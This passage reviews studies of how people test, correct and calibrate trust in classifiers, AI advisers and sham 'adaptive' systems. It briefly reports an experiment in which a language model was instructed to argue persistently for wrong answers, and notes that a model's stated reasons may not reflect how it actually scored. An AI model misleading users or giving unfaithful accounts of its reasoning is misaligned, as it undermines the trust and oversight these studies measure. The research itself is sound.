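In one example, an imaginary ethnographer named Adam sorts interview passages into categories. A software assistant has learned from his earlier work and could finish the job, but if it sorts badly, his research findings may be invalid. The working prototype did a similar task: it sorted messages from online discussion groups by topic.

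The tool first suggests which messages to test, using a green square that is darker for more urgent cases. Kulesza and colleagues built three versions that choose messages differently. One picks messages where the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen topic, is low. Another picks messages whose wording is least similar to the messages the classifier learned from. The third picks messages that contain few or none of the 20 words most useful for telling the topics apart. Adam can follow these suggestions or test any other message.

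He then marks the predicted topic as right, maybe right, maybe wrong or wrong, or picks the correct topic. The tool copies his mark to untested messages that have the same predicted topic and similar enough wording. These inferred tests appear in grey so he can tell them from his own, and he can correct them.

A bar shows coverage, which is the share of predictions that either Adam or the tool has marked. In an example from Groce and colleagues, nine of ten predictions are for very similar messages with the same label, and the tenth is for a message unlike the others. Testing any one of the nine gives 90% coverage, while testing only the tenth gives 10%. If the classifier had given one of the nine similar messages a different label, testing that message would not cover the other eight, because the classifier evidently treats it differently.

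The tool updates the marks, the suggestions and the bar whenever the classifier changes or new messages arrive. If the classifier begins to make predictions unlike those Adam has tested, coverage falls and he can see that he needs to test again. The user study examined only a first assessment, so it did not test whether people notice such a fall or act on it.

### What users found in ten minutes

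Kulesza and colleagues recruited 48 people at a university, none of them computer science majors. Each person used all three versions of the tool and, to represent ad hoc testing, a plain version without suggestions or inferred tests. With each version, they had ten minutes to look for the classifier's mistakes in a different set of 200 messages about cars, motorcycles, computers or religion. The classifier was 85% accurate, so each set contained 30 errors. A classification counted as correct if it matched the discussion group where the message was posted.

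| How the tool chose messages | Errors found (of 30) | Helpfulness (of 7) | Perceived success (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Dissimilar wording | 10.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Few relevant words | 10.0 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| No suggestions (ad hoc) | 6.5 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

All three versions beat ad hoc testing, and the best nearly doubled the number of errors found. The plain version had neither suggestions nor inferred tests, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Even with the best version, people missed about 18 of the 30 errors. They also felt most successful with the version where they found the fewest errors, though the differences between the three versions are small and may be due to chance.

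Participants judged about 55 of the 200 messages per session, and the tool inferred marks for another 62, bringing coverage to 117. When Kulesza and colleagues applied the same participants' marks to a set of 1,448 messages, coverage rose to 623. Coverage includes incorrect marks, so its usefulness depends on how often the inferred marks match the ground truth.

| Mark | Correct when participants made it | Correct when the tool inferred it | Expected if placed at random |
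|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 92% | 92% | about 85% |
| Rejection | 77% if firm, 43% if "maybe" | 19% | about 15% |

The last column follows from the classifier's accuracy. Random approvals would be right about 85% of the time, and random rejections about 15% of the time. The tool's inferred approvals had roughly half the errors of random ones, but its inferred rejections were hardly better than random. This may be partly because some people used "maybe wrong" as a reminder to come back to a message, but that can't be the whole explanation, because inferences from firm rejections were just as poor. The tool's standard of similarity may also have been too loose. It copied a mark whenever two messages scored above 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same mix of words. Kulesza and colleagues suggest trying a different threshold for rejections.

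They consider the damage limited, since the tool inferred only about seven rejections per session and a mistaken one only made the user check a message that was fine. They also write that users could safely skip the inferred approvals, which is too generous for work where errors have serious consequences. With 55 inferred approvals per session and 8% of them wrong, a user who skipped them would miss more than four of the 30 errors because the tool had marked them as correct.

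The ground truth in a study of this kind is also open to question. The study assumes that only the user knows the right answer, but the experimenters needed their own standard to count errors. They used messages from the 1990s that the participants had not written. Groce and colleagues acknowledge that a message's topic can be a matter of opinion, and some of the "mistakes" in people's marks may have been reasonable disagreements with the original author. People testing a classifier on their own mail would know the material better, but could make other mistakes as judges.

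No one knows whether people would test at all outside a laboratory. Kulesza and colleagues expect them to test when the benefits seem to outweigh the effort, much as they would when deciding whether to check a single answer. Groce and colleagues, drawing on experience with spreadsheets, think many users would judge fewer than ten cases.

### Errors made with high confidence

With so few tests, the choice of cases matters a great deal. Groce and colleagues therefore compared the selection methods on a larger scale without human participants, using the existing labels on three collections of text (newsgroup posts, news stories and emails) as the ground truth. They trained two kinds of classifier on 100 to 2,000 examples and used each method to pick 5 to 25 test cases.

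Selecting the cases that the classifier labelled with low confidence exposed the most errors in five of the six combinations of classifier and text collection. The best methods could produce small sets in which 80% of the cases were errors, even though the classifier was 80% accurate. One classifier of news stories mislabelled 3.5% of its inputs, yet 63% of the cases selected for low confidence were errors. The methods worked nearly as well when Groce and colleagues kept only one case from each group of similar ones, so the sets did not simply repeat the same mistake.

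They also simulated two strategies that users might follow by intuition: testing a typical example of each category and testing messages full of relevant words. These usually did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. Even a poor classifier tends to get typical cases right, so someone who tests a mail filter on a few obvious junk messages is likely to overestimate its accuracy.

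Selection by low confidence misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, which Groce and colleagues call surprise failures. They looked at errors where the classifier had given its wrong label a probability above 0.5, then gradually raised that threshold to 0.9. As the threshold rose, selection by low confidence stopped finding errors. Selection by dissimilarity found more of them than random selection at every threshold in three of the six combinations, though it did poorly in one. A message can be unlike any training example and still contain a word or two that makes the classifier confident.

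In the user study, a short message asking for information about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently labelled it as a message about computers. Only 9 of 24 people found the error when the tool selected messages by low confidence, compared with 19 of 23 when it looked for messages without relevant words. Kulesza and colleagues hope to combine the methods for this reason, since a user who tests only the uncertain predictions may assume that the confident ones are correct.

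### Why selected cases misstate reliability

The better a method is at exposing errors, the less its test results resemble the classifier's ordinary performance. Suppose a classifier labels 200 messages and gets 160 right, an accuracy of 80%. The tool selects 25 of these messages for testing, and 20 of those have the wrong label. A user who judged the classifier by these tests alone would think it was right 20% of the time and might stop using it. The same reasoning would put the news classifier's accuracy at 37%, when it was actually 96.5%.

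The distortion was milder in the user study, where people could test whatever they liked. They rejected about 13 of the 55 messages they judged themselves, or 24%, when the true error rate was 15%. With the inferred marks included, the share rejected falls to 20 of 117, or 17%. This is close to the true rate partly by luck, because the inferred marks came mostly from approvals and so fell on messages with fewer errors than average.

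To estimate reliability, the user also needs some cases chosen at random. Random selection is slow at finding errors precisely because it meets them at about the rate at which they occur. The two kinds of test can be combined if the user keeps them apart. In the example, 175 messages remain after the tool has made its selection. If the user tests 35 of these at random and finds 4 errors, the estimated total is

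20 + 175 × (4 ÷ 35) = 40 errors in 200 messages

This gives the correct error rate of 20%, whereas simply pooling the tests would give 24 errors in 60, or 40%. A real sample of 35 could easily contain two errors or seven, so the estimate would be rough but unbiased.

The selected cases are still useful for deciding when to trust the classifier. Someone who sees most low-confidence predictions fail has good reason to be wary of such predictions in future. In Lee and See's terms, this would improve the resolution of their trust, even if its overall level became too low. The experiments do not show whether either change happened, because Kulesza and colleagues did not measure calibrated trust. They counted the errors people found and asked how helpful the tool was and how successful they felt. They could have measured calibrated trust by asking people before and after testing how often they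 thought the classifier was right.

### Testing a language model's scores

The same problem arises when people use a language model to score large numbers of documents. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool for inspecting and correcting such scores. In one example, a clinician wants to score simulated patient records by injury severity. The language model (GPT-4.1) compares records in pairs and gives reasons for each judgement. A separate program then assigns scores that contradict as few of these judgements as possible. Attune turns the reasons into a list of criteria and describes each score with simple rules, such as slow blood flow to the skin combined with an altered mental state.

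In Attune, the user can examine both individual scores and a written description of the rule. They can give any record the score they think it deserves, and Attune tracks how closely its own scores match theirs. They can also change the scoring by moving a record to another score, editing the rules or describing the change in a chat.

Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried the tool for 35 to 40 minutes each. They first spot-checked records at different scores against their own judgement. Each annotated between three and eight records, often because they disagreed with the score. An emergency surgeon among them found that even four or five annotated patients helped to measure progress between rounds of scoring.

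Such a set can show whether particular complaints have been dealt with, but it is a poor guide to overall accuracy. Suppose a user annotates five records because all five scores look wrong. The tracked accuracy starts at zero, however good the other scores are. The user then adjusts the rules until all five scores match, and the tracked accuracy reaches 100%, even if the adjustments have made other scores worse. Attune lets users see which scores a change has affected, which may help them notice this. A fairer test would use records the user picked at random, scored before making any corrections, and left out of the adjustments.

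The written criteria exposed some patterns that would be hard to spot one record at a time. One participant clicked on a criterion, saw that essays about the negative effects of computers scored 7 while those about positive effects scored 8, and suspected a bias. But Chopra and colleagues caution that the criteria and rules come from the model's stated reasons for its judgements, which may not be the real causes. A user who approves a rule may therefore be approving a summary that fits the scores but doesn't describe how the model produced them.

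Participants quickly came to trust the criteria. Some added a criterion of their own, saw that it applied to none of the records, and concluded that the original list was complete. This is weak evidence, because it shows at most that one additional feature was absent from the records. On average, participants rated the scoring quality 4 out of 5.

How much trust the scores deserve depends heavily on the task. In separate tests against expert scores, Attune matched the experts exactly on 60% of simulated patients before any feedback and on 86% after the researchers entered rules from the scoring guidelines. For essays scored from 1 to 6, the figures were 18% and 58%. Chopra and colleagues did not compare the eight participants' trust with the accuracy of the scores they saw, and left measuring trust and overreliance to future work.

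## Does judging or correcting a system make trust more accurate?

A user who tests a learned rule may find many of its errors and still misjudge how often it is right. To see whether trust becomes more accurate, experimenters have to ask people repeatedly how much they trust a system of known reliability while they use it. Judging the system is easiest when people learn after every choice whether it was right. It is harder when they correct a spam filter or adjust a forecast, because they often have only their own judgement to go by.

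### When people see every outcome

Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, simulated quality control in a drinking-glass factory. Thirty people worked with seven warning lights, using each light for 30 rounds. A lit bulb signalled a faulty glass. Participants had only the light to go by when deciding whether to pass a glass or examine it. They then saw the glass's true condition, estimated how often the light had been right so far, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. The lights' accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

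After five rounds, average trust followed the order of the lights' true accuracy, and by round 25 it had stopped changing detectably. Participants' final estimates of accuracy were close to the truth for the three best lights (70%, 80% and 90%). For the three worst (30%, 40% and 50%), the estimates were in the right order but still more than 10 percentage points off. People can evidently calibrate their trust, though the conditions here were unusually favourable. Participants knew when they were moving to a new light, the experimenters spread each light's errors evenly over its rounds, and participants probably kept some sort of count because they had to give an estimate after every round.

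Good estimates did not lead to equally good decisions. In the last five rounds, participants who thought a light was right 71–80% of the time followed it in 79% of cases. Someone with no other information should follow such a light every time, assuming that good and faulty glasses are about equally common. If the light is right 75% of the time and the user departs from it at random, the share of correct decisions is

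0.79 × 0.75 + 0.21 × 0.25 ≈ 0.65

Always following the light would have given 75% accuracy. Participants who thought a light was right only 21–30% of the time still followed it in 54% of cases, though doing the opposite would have worked much better. Calibrated trust is therefore not enough for appropriate reliance, even in a task this simple. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy when they worked with the three best lights, so they probably did not realise how much accuracy they lost by not always following them.

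Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to an AI adviser when they don't learn whether its advice was right. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The experimenters instructed the model to always argue for the correct answer with some participants and always for a wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no advantage for an adviser with a good record.

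It should be much easier to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong than to tell 70% accuracy from 80%. Participants probably failed because their own judgement was a poor check on the advice. An earlier group of 90 students had answered only 47% of the two-option questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The feedback also mainly reduced reliance. Participants relied heavily on the model from the start and cut back when they saw it fail, so they kept trusting the accurate adviser without yet having evidence that it was accurate.

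With practice, people can also learn how far to rely on an AI's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct, and over repeated trials their judgements more closely matched its actual accuracy at each confidence level. In one case, they had partly reversed how they interpreted the AI's confidence by the late trials, when they accepted 73% of the correct answers but also 35% of the wrong ones.

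### Why an error costs more trust than a success earns

In experiments that track trust from one choice to the next, a wrong recommendation usually lowers trust more than a right one raises it. Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016), in *How users adjust trust in automation*, reported this pattern and found that it also depends on how well users do the task themselves and on the outcome. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured these changes in more detail with 75 people, who looked at 150 pictures and later had to recognise them in 40 trials. In each trial, they chose between two pictures, saw the recommendation of an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

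| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error lowered trust roughly two to four times as much as a success raised it. A fair observer would react similarly. Suppose a user keeps a running estimate of the aid's accuracy and moves it one-twentieth of the way towards each new result, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If the estimate is 80%, a right answer is 20 points away and raises it by 1 point, while a wrong answer is 80 points away and lowers it by 4. If the aid really is 80% accurate, ten typical choices include eight successes, which add about 8 points, and two errors, which remove about 8, so the estimate stays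 near 80%. If successes and errors moved the estimate by equal amounts, it would drift to the top of the scale for any aid that was right more than half the time.

By this measure, the participants did not judge errors especially harshly. In a simple average of the table's rows, trust rose about 1.6 points after a success and fell about 4.3 after an error, a ratio of 2.7. The fair ratio for an aid that is 80% accurate is 4. The comparison is loose, because trust need not change in proportion to estimated accuracy.

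Based on the same averages, gains and losses in trust should cancel out when the aid is right about 73% of the time, since 0.73 × 1.6 is about the same as 0.27 × 4.3. In the warning-light experiment, trust rose in lights that were more than about 70% accurate and fell in less accurate ones. Yu and colleagues treat 70% as a threshold that designers should aim to exceed. But the threshold may simply reflect people's initial expectations. If they expect a new system to be right about 70% of the time, their trust will rise when it does better and fall when it does worse, as calibration requires.

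Some other differences in the table are harder to justify. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation to someone who had first chosen correctly, trust fell by 3.7 points if the person kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched to a wrong one. The aid made the same kind of mistake in both cases, so a person's trust partly depends on how they handled the advice. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. A right recommendation also earned more trust when the person's first choice had been wrong (1.9 points, compared with 1.2). They count this as a bias too, but it may be partly reasonable. If pictures that are hard for people are also hard for the aid, success on those pictures is better evidence of its ability.

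After the 40 trials, trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Average trust was therefore higher for the more accurate aids despite these biases, but this alone does not show that trust was calibrated.

People can also overreact to errors. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) describes how people tend to expect automation to be perfect and so give each error too much weight. It also reports that users often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then avoided the algorithm even though they had seen it outperform the human. A running average cannot explain this, because it would give the same mistake equal weight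 whoever made it.

### When the system's reliability changes

The systems discussed so far had constant reliability. An adaptive system may become more or less reliable while its name and appearance stay the same, and the user then has to notice the change.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The ratio was always 51 to 49, which made the task difficult. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could then change their answer, but never learned which answer was correct. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 images, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%.

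Trust did not change detectably in either group, but behaviour did. When participants disagreed with the aid, they adopted its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The two trends clearly differed, although neither was statistically significant on its own. Holland and colleagues conclude that people's use of an aid can change independently of their trust in it.

Participants might switch more often as the aid improves simply because it contradicts them when they are less sure, even if their opinion of it stays the same. If the aid is always right, it contradicts only people who are wrong, and they tend to be less sure of their answers. If it is right only half the time, it also contradicts many people who are right and fairly confident. This explanation is simpler than supposing that participants sensed the change without reporting it.

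Holland and colleagues suspected that feedback would help people calibrate their trust. Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested this in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* by showing 80 people the true answer after every trial, with the same rises and falls in reliability. Trust still did not follow reliability. People who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even in the later blocks, when it had become the less reliable of the two.

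One possible reason is that people rely too much on old evidence. Participants seem to have formed an opinion early and kept it, since their trust hardly moved. Even a user who averaged every result since the start would have raised their estimate of the improving aid's accuracy from 50% to 75% and lowered their estimate of the declining aid's from 100% to 75%. Those averages would themselves have been out of date, because by the end the improving aid was right every time and the declining one only half the time.

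The results may differ from those of the warning-light experiment because participants in that experiment knew when a new system began and estimated its accuracy after every round. In this study, participants rated a general statement, "I can trust the automated system", once every ten trials. They might have noticed the change if asked how many of the last ten recommendations were right. Even so, the result is a reason for caution with adaptive systems, because users can see every outcome and still fail to update their trust.

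### Training a spam filter

Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2009), in *Awareness, Training and Trust in Interaction with Adaptive Spam Filters*, studied how people correct spam filters in everyday use. They visited 43 people at two research organisations, watched them handle their email, interviewed them and gave them a questionnaire. Some used the adaptive filter in the mail program Thunderbird, which learns when its user marks a message as junk or removes the mark. Others had a fixed-rule filter on the mail server, and some had both.

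People who trained their adaptive filter, or added rules to the server's filter, trusted the training process more than those who did neither. Their median score was 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.5. The evidence is modest because the p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which considers a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The group sizes, 25 and 22, also add up to four more people than took part in the study.

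People who trained a filter were no more likely to let it move or delete messages instead of just labelling them. In interviews, participants said that training had increased their trust because they could see the filter improve, but the questionnaire responses showed no effect of training on trust in the filter itself. Cramer and colleagues therefore separate trust in the filter from trust in its ability to learn. They also suggest that people are more willing to train a filter if they already believe that training works. Because they did not assign anyone to train a filter, it is unclear which causes which.

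We can't tell whether the users were too cautious, because nobody measured how accurate their filters were. Those who received email from new clients had good reason to be careful, because losing even an occasional message might outweigh the time saved by automatic deletion. A user can have calibrated trust in a filter and still decide to check the junk folder.

The observations also showed that correction can be unreliable. Of the people with an active Thunderbird filter, 29% did not know it was on. Some mistook the junk button for a delete button and so trained the filter to treat legitimate messages as spam. Others deliberately left borderline spam unmarked to avoid confusing the filter, although these messages would have been the most useful for training it. A user who mistrains a filter and then sees it fail may judge its performance correctly but be wrong about the cause.

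### Correcting errors in images

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) used a system that did not actually learn, to separate the effect of correcting a system from the effect of any improvement the corrections bring. They showed 153 people 90 images in three rounds, with boxes where the system had supposedly detected human faces. In 18 of the images, it had missed a face or boxed something else. Some participants corrected these errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it "updated". The other participants only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers.

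The experimenters had fixed the system's outputs in advance. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether or not it improved. The experimenters had expected people to trust it more if it seemed to respond to their corrections.

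Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Participants could approve a correct image quickly but had to spend time and effort on an incorrect one, so errors may have taken up a larger share of their memory than of the images. Everyone saw the same errors, but correcting them may have given them extra weight, as happens when people test only the cases a tool has selected as likely to be wrong.

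Participants noticed whether the system had improved or deteriorated, but this had no detectable effect on their trust. At the end, the system was 90% accurate for one group and 70% for another, although everyone saw 18 errors in total. Trust should therefore have differed between these groups if it was meant to reflect the system's current performance, but not if it was meant to reflect the whole session. A general trust question leaves open which period people should consider.

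The design also left unclear why people who corrected boxes trusted the system less. They had all heard that the system was learning and had waited for its updates, so their lower trust could have come from the effort of correction or from disappointment with a system that seemed to learn little. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments, the first of which separated these possibilities. It kept accuracy at 80% and varied both whether people corrected the boxes and whether they heard that the system was updating. The analysis covered 107 people in four groups.

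| Measure | Effect of correcting boxes | Effect of hearing that the system updates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Not significant (F = 3.71, reported p = 0.050) | Not significant |
| Trust | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived change over the rounds | More negative (F = 3.95, p < 0.05) | Not significant |

According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback in an objective task lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, regardless of whether the system improved. This describes the 2020 experiment better than the new one, in which neither effect was significant. The new experiment also could not test whether improvement mattered, because the system's accuracy never changed. The only significant effect of correcting boxes was that participants thought the system had become worse. In 2020, perceived change was the only one of the three measures that correction did not detectably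 affect.

These results do not contradict each other. F is a test statistic that grows with the evidence for a difference, and the cut-off for significance in this experiment is about 3.93. Estimated accuracy (3.71) falls just below the cut-off and perceived change (3.95) just above it, so the evidence is almost as strong for the first as for the second, though not strong in either case. A small negative effect of correction remains plausible, but the new experiment does not independently confirm it, because two of its four groups consist of participants from 2020.

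Telling participants that the system was updating made no detectable difference on any measure, which counts against disappointment as the main explanation. But the participants who were told this were only mildly convinced, giving an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly. A more convincing sham adaptation might have had a greater effect.

### Why estimates fell for images and rose for texts

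In the image experiment, participants' estimates of accuracy were lower in the third round than in the first, whether or not they corrected the boxes. The other two experiments in the 2026 paper found the opposite. In these, participants saw short textbook passages that a classifier had labelled as history or computer science, along with the five words that had contributed most to each label. They saw three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier was again right 80% of the time throughout.

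Some participants only reviewed the results for what they believed was quality control, some corrected wrong labels, and some also edited the list of words. All participants rated how relevant the words were. The type of feedback had no detectable effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment. But in the first experiment, with 144 crowd workers, accuracy estimates rose with each round. In the second, with 94 computer science students, they were higher in the third round than in the first.

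In the first text experiment, everyone saw the passages in the same order, so the last errors might have been less noticeable. The second experiment varied the order, and estimates still rose, but by less. The round accounted for roughly 17% of the variation in estimates in the first experiment and 5% in the second. Part of the original rise may have come from the order of the passages, or from the difference between crowd workers and students.

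Honeycutt and colleagues explain the opposite trends by how objective the feedback was. When a box misses a face, anyone can see the error, but the box doesn't show why it happened, and the user has to correct it. With the five-word lists, there is no single correct answer. Participants who compared the system's words with their own choices may gradually have come to find its reasoning sensible and moved their view closer to the system's. Those who edited the list might also have felt that they were shaping the system to suit them rather than correcting its mistakes.

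The first part of this explanation is more convincing than the second. Estimates rose even among people who edited nothing and did not think the system was learning, so the increase did not require a feeling of influence. Reading and rating the words is a better explanation, because every group did that. But participants had to estimate how often the labels were right, and the labels were as objective as the faces. The two tasks also differed in the number of items and in whether people saw an explanation. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. A cleaner experiment would use the same passages and labels for everyone and show the words to only half of the participants.

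It is also unclear whether trust became less accurate in either task. Honeycutt and colleagues interpret the fall as growing distrust and the rise as misplaced trust, but they tested estimates only against those from other rounds, not against the true figure of 80%, so either change could have brought estimates closer to the truth. Still, people's estimates changed while the system's accuracy stayed constant, so users who rely on their general impression may believe that an adaptive system is getting better or worse when it is not.

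### Forecasts that users may adjust

Correcting a system may make people slightly more critical of it, but being allowed to change its output makes them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money if the forecasts they used were more accurate.

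Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 73% when they could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts, and to 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment with 816 people, the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. When participants could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control rather than a real chance to fix the forecasts.

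Participants benefited from using the model because it forecast better than they did. In the second round of a third experiment, people who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. The average error was 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely. The difference between 18.2 and 17.9 is too small to show that the limited adjustments helped. If we judge reliance by the strategy people chose, using the model was the right decision, so letting people adjust it made their reliance more appropriate.

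This does not mean that their trust was better calibrated. In the first two experiments, participants who could adjust the model used it more than those who could not, but the two groups did not differ notably in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its error. In the third experiment, participants who had been able to adjust the model did rate it more highly relative to themselves. But the comparison group may have had too high an opinion of their own ability, because in the first round they had only looked at the model's forecasts. They had made no forecasts themselves and received no feedback on how well they would have done.

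Dietvorst and colleagues also did not compare good models with bad ones, which a test of calibration would require. A supplementary experiment suggests that people are more likely to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from a model or a person. Letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's from 21% to 41%.

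An increase of this kind helps only when the source deserves it. Suppose the right to adjust raises use of a model from 47% to 70%, and ignore the effect of the adjustments themselves. If the model's average error is 6.3 percentiles smaller than the user's own, as in the third experiment (24.5 − 18.2), the average error across all users falls by

0.23 × 6.3 ≈ 1.4 percentiles

If the model's error were 6.3 percentiles larger than the user's, the same increase in use would raise the average error by 1.4 percentiles. To find out whether the model's error is larger or smaller than their own, users would have to compare both the model's original forecasts and their own with the actual outcomes.

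## Can users tell real adaptation from sham adaptation?

In one of the image experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, some participants heard that a system was learning from their corrections when it was not. Researchers call this sham adaptation. The idea comes from medicine, where patients often feel better after taking a placebo because they expect it to work, so a drug must do better than a placebo to be judged effective. Adaptation can be tested the same way. If users can validate it by experience, they should rate real adaptation above a sham.

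Suppose three groups of people use the chat assistant for a month and rate its answers from 1 to 7. (The numbers are invented.)

| What people hear | What the assistant does | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| It does not adapt | Does not adapt | 4.0 |
| It adapts to you | Does not adapt | 4.7 |
| It adapts to you | Adapts | 5.0 |

Of the one-point difference between the first and last groups, 0.7 comes from the description and only 0.3 from anything the assistant does, so comparing only those two groups would overstate the effect of the adaptation. The difference between the last two groups shows whether people can tell real adaptation from sham. Many experiments compare only the first two groups, which shows how far a description can move ratings but not whether people would have rated a real adaptation even higher.

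A system that changes at random is a stricter comparison than one that never changes, because people who notice only that the system changes will be equally impressed by the random and real versions. A reversed rule, which does the opposite of what should help, gives the largest contrast.

Users who rate real and sham adaptation equally may well be right, because the real adaptation may not help. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged 54.6% of personalised language model responses to be no better than generic ones. The test works best when the experimenter knows from another measure, such as task performance, that the real adaptation helps.

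### Puzzles that seemed to adapt

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble the letters of 20 words. Everyone received the same words in random order. They told one group that the puzzles would not adapt, and another that wrong answers would lead to easier puzzles and right answers to harder ones. They told a third group that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through their webcam and choose puzzles to suit them. This group's webcams were on, but no software analysed the images. Of the 369 people recruited, they excluded 114, mostly for failing questions about the instructions, and analysed the results of the remaining 255.

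The group with the error rule could have checked it, since they knew the rule and could see how long each new puzzle was. Kosch and colleagues included this group for that reason and use the word "self-validate" for this kind of checking. The webcam group could not do this because they were never told how stress would change the puzzles.

| What people heard | Puzzles adapted well (1–7) | Adapted to performance (5–35) | Adapted to stress (5–35) | Puzzles solved |
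|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.54 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 70.6% |
| Adapts to errors | 4.30 | 23.5 | 16.6 | 71.1% |
| Adapts to webcam readings | 4.00 | 21.3 | 19.1 | 67.6% |

People who could have checked the rule were the most convinced that the puzzles had adapted to their performance. They also rated their own performance higher than the control group did, before and after the task, although the groups did not differ detectably in how many puzzles they solved. Each person was in only one group, so practice cannot explain the difference in ratings.

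Kosch and colleagues conclude that participants did not validate the system. They suggest that confirmation bias made an easy puzzle after a mistake stand out more than a hard one. But the rule may also have seemed to work simply because people tend to fail on hard puzzles, and a puzzle drawn at random after a hard one will usually be easier.

Suppose that 5 of the 20 puzzles are easy, 10 medium and 5 hard, and that someone solves all the easy ones, 7 of the medium ones and 2 of the hard ones. This adds up to 70%, about the average in the experiment. With the puzzles in random order, we would expect the following:

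| | Next puzzle is easier than the last | Next puzzle is harder than the last | Next puzzle is an easy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a mistake | 53% | 13% | 26% |
| After a right answer | 24% | 41% | 24% |

A participant who compared each puzzle with the one before would find that mistakes usually led to easier puzzles and right answers more often led to harder ones, as described. The better check is to compare how common easy puzzles are after mistakes and after right answers, as shown in the last column. Under a real rule, they should be much more common after mistakes, but here they are about equally common. Some participants may therefore have checked the rule by making the first comparison, which is the natural one, and wrongly concluded that the rule was real. The ratings cannot distinguish these participants from those who never checked.

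In a second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. Half started with the AI and half without, so practice favoured neither condition overall. All the words now had five letters, which removed length as a clue. Before starting, participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They actually solved about 24.5 with it and 24.3 without it.

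Participants rated the AI condition higher both before and after the task. Ratings of both conditions fell by similar amounts after use, so experience made people less optimistic in general but left most of the gap in place. Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger benefit from the AI did somewhat better with it (r = 0.28). They take this as partial support for the idea that belief affects performance, but the correlation could also arise if people who had the AI second, after more practice, both expected more and did better.

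### How long a false description lasts

Lowering people's expectations in advance would be a natural remedy. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried this with 64 people, who saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then said which of two letters it was. The pause before each letter varied at random in both halves of the task. In one half, the researchers told participants that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress, which it supposedly measured through electrodes on their fingers. In the other half, they told participants that the AI was off and the pace was random.

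Some participants had read that the AI improved performance and reduced stress, and others that it worsened performance, increased stress and was unreliable. People expected to do better with the AI even after reading the negative description. Across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at an average of 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. They actually got about 180 right either way.

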